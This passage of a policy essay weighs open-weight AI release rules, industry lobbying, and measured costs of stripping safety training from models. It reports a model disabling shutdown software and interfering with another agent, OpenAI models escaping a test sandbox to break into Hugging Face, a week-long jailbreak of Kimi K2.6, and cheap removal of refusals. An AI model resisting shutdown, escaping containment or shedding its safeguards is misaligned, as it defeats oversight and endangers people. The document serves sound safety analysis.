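程 and the technology site IT之家 list the test without guardrails as a condition of L2, while 刘 and 赵 say it applies to every model that DeepSeek plans to publish. 赵 says DeepSeek switches off the protections on its service to approximate what outsiders will have once they hold the weights. But outsiders can also remove the refusals trained into the model or fine-tune it for harm. A test that switches off only the external filters therefore measures only what a casual user could get from a fresh download. OpenAI and Thinking Machines went further by fine-tuning their models to find the worst case, and an absolute claim about a public model needs that kind of evidence.

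The grades also depend on what other companies do. The invented scores below show how one unchanged model could move through all three levels.

| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Grade of a model scoring 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 | 64 | L3 |
| June | 60 | 75 | L2 |
| October | 68 | 82 | L1 |

This makes some sense, because once people can download a model that scores 68, withholding one that scores 65 protects much less than it did in January. But competitors' progress has also made the model that scores 65 easier to publish. By October DeepSeek no longer has to carry out a red-line analysis of it, even if 65 was always a dangerous score.

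### How small steps cross a threshold

A relative rule has a more serious problem when several developers follow it. On the earlier scale, the threshold is 70, the strongest public model is at 50, and a release may add up to 5 points. If five companies in turn each publish a model 4 points above the previous best, every release follows the rule, but the fifth reaches the threshold.

| Release | Capability | Added since the last release | Added since the start |
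|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Company B | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Company C | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Company D | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Company E | 70 | 4 | 20 |

Every company follows the rule, and company E reaches the threshold with a step no larger than anyone else's. If releases come three months apart, the public level reaches the threshold in 15 months. A stricter rule would only delay this. With steps of 2 points, the public level would reach 70 after ten releases instead of five.

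In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations make a closely related criticism of OpenAI. They describe the comparison of gpt-oss with existing models as sensible on its face but dependent on "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Their criticism applies well to OpenAI's comparison with existing models, but less well to its claim that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold, because that threshold does not rise when a competitor publishes a stronger model.

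The objection also depends on the dangerous level staying fixed. Over 15 months, software companies might patch many vulnerabilities and governments might improve the screening of DNA orders. An attack that would have succeeded at level 70 might then require level 80. This is why Thinking Machines wants to release models in stages while defences improve. But a relative rule lets developers take the next step as soon as they have a model ready, even if defences haven't improved.

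### Keeping an absolute limit

The obvious remedy is to require that a release both add little to what is public and stay below a fixed threshold. In the example, companies A to D could still publish, but company E could not. Developers could also compare each release with what was public on a fixed starting date. Company B's model, 8 points above that starting level, would then exceed a 5-point limit long before the public level reached 70.

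OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss. DeepSeek applies both at L2 and L3, where comparison with other models determines the grade and the red-line analysis then sets a limit meant to hold regardless of what competitors publish. According to 程, DeepSeek also records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release when it estimates risk, which directly addresses the problem of small steps. L1 has no such limit, so if another company publishes a model beyond the red line, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one after an ordinary safety assessment. Thinking Machines says that a relative finding is not enough and also considers ease of use, but it still based its release of Inkling on a comparison with existing open-weight models.

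An absolute limit works only while every capable developer observes one. If company E ignores the threshold and publishes a model at 70, the access floor rises for everyone, and companies A to D have lost a competitive advantage by holding back. After that, a careful developer protects very little by withholding a model at 71. The absolute limit is therefore most useful before anyone crosses the threshold, and the relative test becomes more reasonable afterwards. This favors a limit that applies to all developers, because a single company's restraint can only delay the first dangerous release until a competitor catches up.

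Someone also has to set the limit, and a company that sets its own can raise it. The term "red line" means little unless outsiders know what risk it stands for. 程 lists measuring DeepSeek's safety margin among the industry's unsolved problems.

### Who checks the claims

In all three cases, the company that wanted to publish the model also made the final judgement. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI decided on gpt-oss under its own framework, without outside oversight. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, legal, policy and product. 刘 reports that the committee invites outside experts when necessary, but doubts whether companies will enforce their safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek promises to publish a summary of its evaluations and reasoning with each model, which would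 let outsiders examine the argument, though not necessarily the full internal record.

Thinking Machines gave four outside organizations access to Inkling at a more useful time, before its release, when a bad result could still have stopped it. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how the model responded to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. Thinking Machines still made the release decision and had no obligation to accept the outside findings.

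DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of its V4-Pro-0813 model from Concordia AI, the group that helped Z.ai write its risk framework. Concordia published the assessment on 25 November, according to 程. Such an assessment can keep people from downloading a dangerous model only if the developer receives it before publishing the weights.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, examined the October version of V4.1-Flash without money or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through the public interface and found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several respects. But when Fangcun warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the model had explicit instructions to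 allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The model often appeared to recognise it was being tested, so Fangcun cautioned that it might behave differently in ordinary use.

These results show how the unmodified model behaves, but not how much a modified copy could help someone planning a biological or cyber attack, so they cannot settle either the absolute or the relative claim about misuse. To test that, researchers would have to modify the weights. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, points out in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open-weight models give independent researchers more opportunity for scrutiny than closed ones. Anyone can therefore check a developer's claim after the model is published, but if the claim turns out to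 be wrong, it is too late to prevent the release.

Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that impose stricter conditions on more capable models, so that the public does not have to take each developer's word. Governments have not yet set these standards. Zhang reports that official bodies in the United States and Britain have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for implementing it.

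## The argument that open release protects more than restriction would

A rule requiring developers to withhold weights could make the public less safe. Supporters of open release argue that defenders would lose models they need against attackers, that criminals would continue to misuse closed models, and that one developer's restraint achieves little once a less careful developer publishes. In July 2026, much of the AI industry made a version of this argument in Washington, where officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

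### The July 2026 letter

On 20 July, four days after the launch of Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. According to The Decoder, officials had since 2025 explored putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. Advisers who preferred light regulation at first blocked these efforts, but Kimi K3 and staff changes at the White House strengthened their opponents.

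The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which does not mention China. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, give customers control over their own data and keep a few companies from dominating AI. They concede that the risks are "real and distinct" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing access and shared evaluation tools.

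The first 25 signatories had a clear commercial interest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Many sell products used to run open models, such as Nvidia's chips and Dell's servers. OpenAI and Google signed later, and by 3 August the list had passed 270 companies and organisations. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, because the company sells closed models. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed it among the opponents of open models. Axios reported that Anthropic became the most prominent company not to sign.

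The White House did not impose a general restriction. It defended open models while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In August it left open models out of its voluntary AI framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* summarises a Nikkei Asia report in which a source at one leading laboratory said Chinese developers still feared a US ban in November.

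### Defenders and the Hugging Face intrusion

An attacker with a strong model can quickly search a company's software for flaws. If the company's engineers have a comparable model, they can search first and fix what they find. They can also use it to understand an attack that has already happened, as Hugging Face did in July.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face did not yet know which models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material through commercial services to leading closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests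 because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own machines. They used it to put the events in order, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and the log and the credentials in it never left the company. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. In it, the company reported recovering about 17,600 actions and said that open-weight models, above all GLM-5.2, had helped decipher most of the intruder's encrypted material.

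David Sacks, a White House adviser, cited the case as a reason to stop limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this figure is one developer's claim. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to choose a capable model in advance and have it ready on their own machines. It says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

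The case shows that an open-weight model can be very useful to a defender, but it doesn't show that the defender's model must be as capable as the attacker's. The intruders included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators rated GLM-5.2 about level with an American model released six months earlier. The investigators did well with GLM-5.2 despite its being weaker, but they were analysing an attack afterwards, and stopping one in progress may require a more capable model.

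Closed-model companies could solve part of the problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted service. But investigators would still have to send sensitive logs outside their organization, and a government could still cut off the service. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to National Law Review, most of the world lost access to Fable until 1 July, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. A security team in Paris or Nairobi could have kept using a downloaded model throughout.

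The marginal test also applies to the benefits of release. A developer that defends a release by saying it adds little to what attackers can already download must accept that it may also add little for defenders. Hugging Face needed a capable open-weight model, and it would still have had GLM-5.2 if developers had withheld the next, stronger one.

### How long defence takes

In his reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei disputes the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as his main example. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as an unproven worry that testing should settle.

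The underlying question is how long each side needs once it has the model. Let *a* be the time attackers need to prepare an attack and *d* the time defenders need to find the weakness, fix it and get the fix to everyone at risk. If defenders get the model *h* days before attackers do, then

Exposure = d − a − h, or zero if that is negative

The figures below are invented.

| Target | Defence takes (d) | Attack takes (a) | Head start (h) | Exposure |
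|---|---|---|---|---|
| A website its owner can fix directly | 5 days | 10 days | None | None |
| Software on customers' machines | 60 days | 10 days | None | 50 days |
| The same software, with early access for defenders | 60 days | 10 days | 45 days | 5 days |
| People without immunity to a new virus | 3 years | 6 months | 45 days | About 2.4 years |

Hugging Face controlled the affected machines, and on 16 July, three days after the intruder's last recorded action, it announced that it had rebuilt them and closed the route the intruder used. Software that runs on other people's machines takes longer to fix because every owner has to install the update. Hospitals and factories often postpone updates to equipment they cannot easily switch off. A patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, so owners who delay may be in more danger after it is released.

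When a developer publishes weights without warning, everyone gets the model on the same day and *h* is zero. A developer that wants to release openly can still give defenders early access. This is a practical answer to much of the cyber problem, and the letter's signatories do not discuss it. A few weeks of early access does little against biological threats. Covid-19 vaccinations outside trials began about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Some measures, such as screening DNA orders, need no vaccine, but governments and companies would have to put them in place before an attack.

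The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, whose users can find and repair flaws together. The comparison works better for finding flaws in a model than for repairing them, because people who want dangerous help from a model will not install the corrected version.

### Misuse of closed models

The signatories are right that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. OpenAI's closed models attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders also misuse closed models, and they can often obtain many accounts. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. The same article cites a Forbes report that a hacker attacked as many as 100 organisations using DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude. Withholding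 the Chinese weights would have removed only some of that hacker's tools.

Restricting weights would not stop attackers if they could get the same help just as easily from a closed model. But misuse of a closed service leaves traces that the company can act on, as Anthropic did against the platform that gave virus researchers covert access to Claude. The people behind a banned account can open another, but they have to start again and risk being caught again, whereas nobody can cut off access to a copy on a private computer.

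The security company Mindgard encountered this difference when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. CBS News reports that its researchers spent a week getting the model to drop its restrictions, and it then produced information about bombs and chemical weapons. They did not change the weights, so the same kind of attack can work on a closed model. Mindgard reported the weakness to Moonshot and had received no reply. Because the weights are public, even a fast fix would have reached only the people who chose to install it.

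### The Open-Weight Paradox

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the Brazilian government adviser Gomes (2026) argues that if governments restrict access to open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, while the danger might fall only slightly.

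Gomes first argues that few countries can build their own models. Of the 39 countries with major public cloud facilities, 30 offer the graphics chips that AI needs, and most of this capacity is in the United States and China. Open weights let other countries adapt a model that someone else has paid to train. Restricting them would therefore greatly hurt a ministry in Brazil or Kenya, which might then use whatever it could find. Gomes also objects that restricting weights leaves some closed models vulnerable, because customers who can fine-tune a model through a paid service can also undo its refusals.

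He cites chip smuggling as evidence of displacement. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year. He also cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions when they badly want something, but not that evasion cancels the benefit of restriction. The smugglers had to pay more and risk prison, and biosecurity experts aren't worried about office workers who use a prohibited chatbot to write emails.

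Displacement also matters less for open weights than for hosted services, because people who run a model privately are already unmonitored. If a developer withheld a new model, some people who would have downloaded it would use a monitored service instead. Others would use an older public model, which is equally unsupervised but less capable. Gomes is more persuasive about a ban on hosting. If American cloud companies had to drop Chinese models, customers who now use them under some supervision might move to private servers or foreign hosts.

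Gomes wants safeguards in the chips that run AI, starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, report regularly that they comply, and bind the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them without permission. If the last rule worked, those models would no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense, because people could not download them and run them wherever they liked. So on the models that matter most for dangerous capabilities, Gomes is closer to the advocates of restriction than his title suggests.

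The plan would also take years to have much effect. Gomes acknowledges that chips without these features will stay in use for a long time, and compares the transition to the gradual phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals. The comparison makes the plan look more effective against misuse than it would be, because a single old server may be enough to run a dangerous model, whereas each old refrigerator does only a little damage to the ozone layer.

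### When another developer publishes

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that a model one company considers too dangerous to publish "can be freely published by another with minimal evaluation". The access floor depends on the strongest public model, so the most permissive developer near the frontier sets it for everyone.

Even when most developers are careful, it is hard to ensure that none of them publishes a dangerous model. Suppose six developers have models above a dangerous threshold, and each has a 90% chance of withholding the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all six withhold is 0.9⁶, or 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one publishes. If each were 99% likely to withhold, that chance would fall to about 6%. A rule that binds all six can lower the risk further, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

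National restrictions have the same weakness. A US ban on Chinese weights would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can copy the files, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. Gomes also doubts that any single country can contain the spread.

Restraint by developers is still useful. The companies with the strongest models already keep them closed, which is one reason the public has weaker ones. National Law Review cites US government evaluations that put leading Chinese open models six to eight months behind the American frontier in mid-2026. If Anthropic or OpenAI published its best model, the public would immediately have access to a stronger model than any it has now. A developer's refusal to publish such a model makes a difference until someone else publishes an equally strong one.

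### What the delay is worth

How long that takes depends on the few developers able to build a comparable model. Chinese companies released 16 models in one month, according to NDTV Profit, but most releases are no more capable than the best model already public. Moonshot's major releases have come roughly six months apart. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said the gap could grow to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

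Since 19 November, US rules have restricted the remote supply of advanced computing to Chinese companies, though some existing suppliers have until February to get permission. Remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips another fifth, according to estimates in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip into 2027. If the rules hold, they could make each refusal by a leading developer more valuable, because the next comparable public model would arrive later.

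Delaying a model's release postpones attacks and gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model would create a 1% annual chance of an attack that kills ten million people. Withholding it for six months would avoid about a 0.5% chance of that attack, or 50,000 expected deaths. If the danger were real, even a temporary delay could therefore justify a large loss of ordinary benefits. If the model could not help anyone carry out such an attack, the delay would save no lives, and researchers and businesses would lose six months' use of the model.

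How well defenders can prepare depends on what the developer does in the meantime. If defenders with private access to the model fixed a fifth of the remaining serious software flaws each month, about half would be left after three months and a quarter after six. A developer that locks the model away gives them no such help. In biology, six months would be only an eighth of a four-year programme to prepare vaccines and other defences. So one developer's refusal to release its model allows the least preparation in the field where Amodei thinks attackers have the greatest advantage. This is a good reason to include China in safety testing, as he insists.

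### Whether Chinese developers are becoming more careful

The claim that somebody else will always publish rests largely on the expectation that Chinese companies will, and several of them have recently shown some caution. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, Z.ai is holding back the weights of GLM-5.4, and DeepSeek has set conditions for its strongest releases. If the most likely publishers all hesitate, any one company's refusal to publish keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading for longer.

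DeepSeek would loosen its restraint, however, if another company published a stronger model, because its conditions depend on what is already public (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). Laboratories also face financial pressure to publish. The smaller Chinese laboratories make no profit and need a steady run of new models to attract investors, Hindustan Times reports. A DeepSeek engineer told Nikkei Asia that he rejected calls for a slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit.

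The Chinese government could change this more than the companies can. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in a July speech, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source but also warned about how fast AI was advancing. On 16 October his ministries proposed that companies obtain a licence before exporting the core technology of their most advanced models, including the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that this would apply to any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures.

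No Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test by October, since the largest training runs had used about a fifth of the amount it requires. Four recent models, including Kimi K3, passed the second. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft would not restrict access through websites and programming interfaces, so a Chinese company could still sell its strongest model abroad as a closed service.

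A licensing rule like this could change the decisions of all Chinese developers at once, which voluntary policies cannot do. But ChinaTalk judges that Beijing wrote the controls on frontier models mainly to protect intellectual property. So officials could approve a dangerous model that brings China influence and block a harmless one that contains valuable engineering. It is also unclear when publishing weights counts as an export. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3.1 Pro in early November, while the ministries were still taking comments.

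For now, Chinese caution makes the claim less certain but does not refute it. A few companies and one government could considerably lengthen the time between dangerous releases, but developers elsewhere also publish large models and would not need a Chinese licence. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing all models, open and closed, and admitting only those that pass to the American market. That would give Moonshot or Mistral a reason to build safer models, because both want American customers. It would have much less influence on a developer that is content to give its weights away.

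## How much it costs to remove a model's safeguards

The $200 removal cost in the worked example for gpt-oss-120b comes from work on a 2023 model. Researchers and journalists have since reported how much money or time it took to remove the safeguards from many other models, and the figure is usually much lower.

The safeguards here are the model's trained refusals, which come with the weights. They are cheap to remove because developers add them late in training, using relatively little data, and the model's underlying knowledge stays intact. Someone who removes them only has to undo that late training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which the weights critical to safety made up about 3% of a model's parameters and were separate from those that made it useful.

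People remove refusals either by training the model a little further or by editing its weights directly without training, which is known as abliteration.

### Measured costs since 2023

In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models with one graphics chip and less than $200. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general ability.

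Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) described removing the safeguards from a Llama 3 model of the same size in 45 minutes, for under $2.50. That is roughly an eightieth of the earlier budget, mostly because of better algorithms. The paper estimates that removal took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Half an hour on a free online service was enough for the smaller Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters.

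Removing safeguards also takes very little data. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. He also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough.

The people in these studies knew how to train models, but in May 2026 the Financial Times showed that removing safeguards no longer takes that skill. The newspaper used publicly available software to remove the guardrails from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its investigation, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The article does not specify what computer was used. The software's creator claimed he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the problem "a known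 technical challenge facing all open models".

Some researchers now report the cost only in passing. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), a paper on defences, includes a deliberately harmful model as a reference. Training this 7-billion-parameter model on 2,500 harmful examples took 62 seconds on four Nvidia H200 chips. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) puts the cost of weakening refusals at about $9 for gpt-oss-120b and $25 for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. More than half of each sum went on generating the training examples.

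| Date | Model | Time or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, up to 70 billion parameters | Under $200 | Lermen and colleagues |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | *Badllama 3* |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 5 minutes, under $0.50 | *Badllama 3* |
| May 2026 | Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes | The Irish Times |
| June 2026 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62 seconds on four chips, or about $0.17 at $2.50 per chip-hour | *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* |
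| October 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | About $9, including data | *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* |
| October 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | About $25, including data | *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* |

The rows do not show a clear trend, because the researchers used different models, counted different expenses and defined success differently. The October 2026 figures are for weakening refusals, which may leave some in place. Still, replacing the $200 removal cost in the earlier example with $9 lowers the entry cost of gpt-oss-120b from $470 to $279, of which $250 is rent for the hardware that runs it. A further fall in the price of removal would make almost no difference, since it could save at most $9.

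Rules based on computing power also don't cover changes this small. Gomes points out that under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant, and that removing refusals takes too little computing to count. At the chips' top speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the 62-second run could have used at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations. The Commission treats the use of 10²³ calculations, about 400,000 times more, as one sign that a model is general-purpose AI.

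### Whether newer models resist removal

Removing safeguards might become more expensive if developers trained refusals more deeply into their models. Young looked for this trend by comparing five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. He gave every model the same limited search budget and had an automatic judge count how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused.

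After one family of methods, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. After a different method, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Only one increase, in OLMo, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Gemma also seemed to have become harder to change when tested on a set of requests for malicious code, but the result reversed on the public test sets. Young tested what a fixed, modest budget achieves, so even the larger increases do not show that a model's refusals would survive more persistent attempts to remove them. Whether developers can build refusals that would survive is the problem of tamper resistance.

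It is also hard to tell whether a model has stopped refusing. Many researchers count a refusal whenever an answer contains a phrase such as "I cannot", but a model can avoid the phrase and still give no help. Young cites an unreviewed comparison in which phrase-matching found 3 to 5 refusals per hundred requests, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. In his own experiments, the two methods agreed on average but typically differed by 7 points for any one model. Some claims of near-total removal may therefore be too strong. Any overstatement matters less than it seems, because a model that refuses a third of requests still answers the rest, and a private user can ask again as often as they like.

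Some models have few safeguards to remove. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 allow it to help develop cyber exploits as released, so there is no removal cost for that use.

### The Safety Gap study

A low price for removing a model's refusals does not show how much dangerous help they prevented. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, one of the groups that later tested Inkling, tried to measure this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They tested five sizes of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the refusals by training each model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and in most cases also made an abliterated version.

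They then measured two things. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking that the model gets right. The questions ask for background knowledge and are mostly harmless in themselves, so even a cautious model will answer them. Willingness, which the researchers call compliance, is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model tries to fulfil. They wrote 283 such requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks, and another language model judged the answers. The study's main measure multiplies the two:

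Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × willingness

Safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removal − effective dangerous capability before

A model that knows everything and refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that answers eagerly and is always wrong.

The largest Llama model answered 85% of the biology questions correctly and complied with 3% of the dangerous biology requests, so its score before removal was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After training on the 51 examples, it still answered 85% of the questions correctly but complied with 80% of the requests, for a score of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The safety gap is the difference, about 0.65. For the smallest Llama model, the score rose from about 0.01 (0.57 × 0.02) to 0.33 (0.57 × 0.58), a gap of 0.32.

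| Llama model | Accuracy in biology after removal | Willingness before | Willingness after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, which is good evidence that safety training had left the knowledge in place. This also explains much of why the gap grows with model size. Larger models know more, but refusals keep their scores near zero, so removing the refusals raises their scores more. The rest of the growth occurs because the training that removed the refusals worked better on larger models. After training on the 51 examples, the largest model answered 80% of requests and the smallest only 58%. Each cause accounts for roughly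 half of the difference between the largest and smallest models' scores after removal.

The gap generally widens with scale, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but it shrinks between 8 and 70 billion parameters because Llama 3.3 already complied with 18% of the dangerous requests before anyone altered it. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% as released, and training on the harmful examples lowered its score. Part of the gap's growth across the Qwen family therefore comes from small models that already refused few requests.

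A developer who tests only the released version of a model would learn little about the worst case. The released versions of Llama's 1-billion and 405-billion-parameter models look almost equally safe in biology, scoring 0.01 and 0.03. After their safeguards are removed, the larger model scores twice as high as the smaller one.

The researchers also trained the models on harmless data, to imitate a business adapting a model for ordinary work. The data contained only safe answers, many of them refusals. Yet 50 such examples raised the rate at which the largest Llama model complied with dangerous biology requests from 3% to 60%, and 1,000 raised it to 77%. A company can therefore remove a model's refusals by accident, and may then offer the model to the public without knowing it has done so.

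The scores are only a rough guide to danger. A willing model that knew nothing would still score 0.25 by guessing at random among four answers. The product also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous tasks as at harmless questions on the same subject, and the researchers warn that this may overstate what it can do. They studied only two families of models, with fairly simple safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, add that their small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do, which would make the scores too low. A score of 0.68 shows that the model has broad textbook knowledge and will usually try to answer, not that it gives 68% of the help an attacker needs.

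### What a modified model loses

Attackers who remove a model's safeguards lose almost none of its general ability, as measured by multiple-choice exams. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Removing safeguards by abliteration lowered the worst-affected model's score from 74.7% to 72.6%. Another model lost 0.2 points and the other four gained slightly, so most of these changes are probably noise.

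Further training to remove safeguards harms a model's written answers more than its multiple-choice accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the replies. Most of the retrained models scored 10 to 30 points lower than the originals, although their accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge exam had hardly changed. The exam only requires a model to pick a letter, which it can still do when its explanations have become worse. Larger models lost less. After training on the 51 harmful examples, the smallest Llama model fell from 0.80 to 0.58 on the trivia questions, and the largest fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Abliterated models scored within a few points of their originals.

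Abliteration can still change a model in ways that neither kind of test would catch. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares original and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model on an economic decision task. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any difference must be a side effect. Abliteration made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident, and worse instruction-following did not explain the changes. An attacker who wants facts from a model may never notice such a shift, but it could matter more to someone who lets the model act on its own.

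These results conflict less than they appear to, because they depend on how someone removed the refusals and what the researchers measured. Young adds that removal software uses a quick check to limit damage to the model, but that this check did not reliably limit the loss of ability. He also cites a study of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's refusals, in which accuracy fell by up to 92%. The models in that study had learned to refuse harmless subjects, so the researchers could check the answers. A careless modification may therefore reduce a model's ability considerably, but careful ones reduce it so little that the loss offers hardly any protection.

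### Removal and adaptation

Removing a model's safeguards makes it comply with requests it would have refused, while adaptation, the second part of the entry cost, makes it better at the task. Reports that someone removed a model's safeguards in ten minutes often fail to distinguish between the two.

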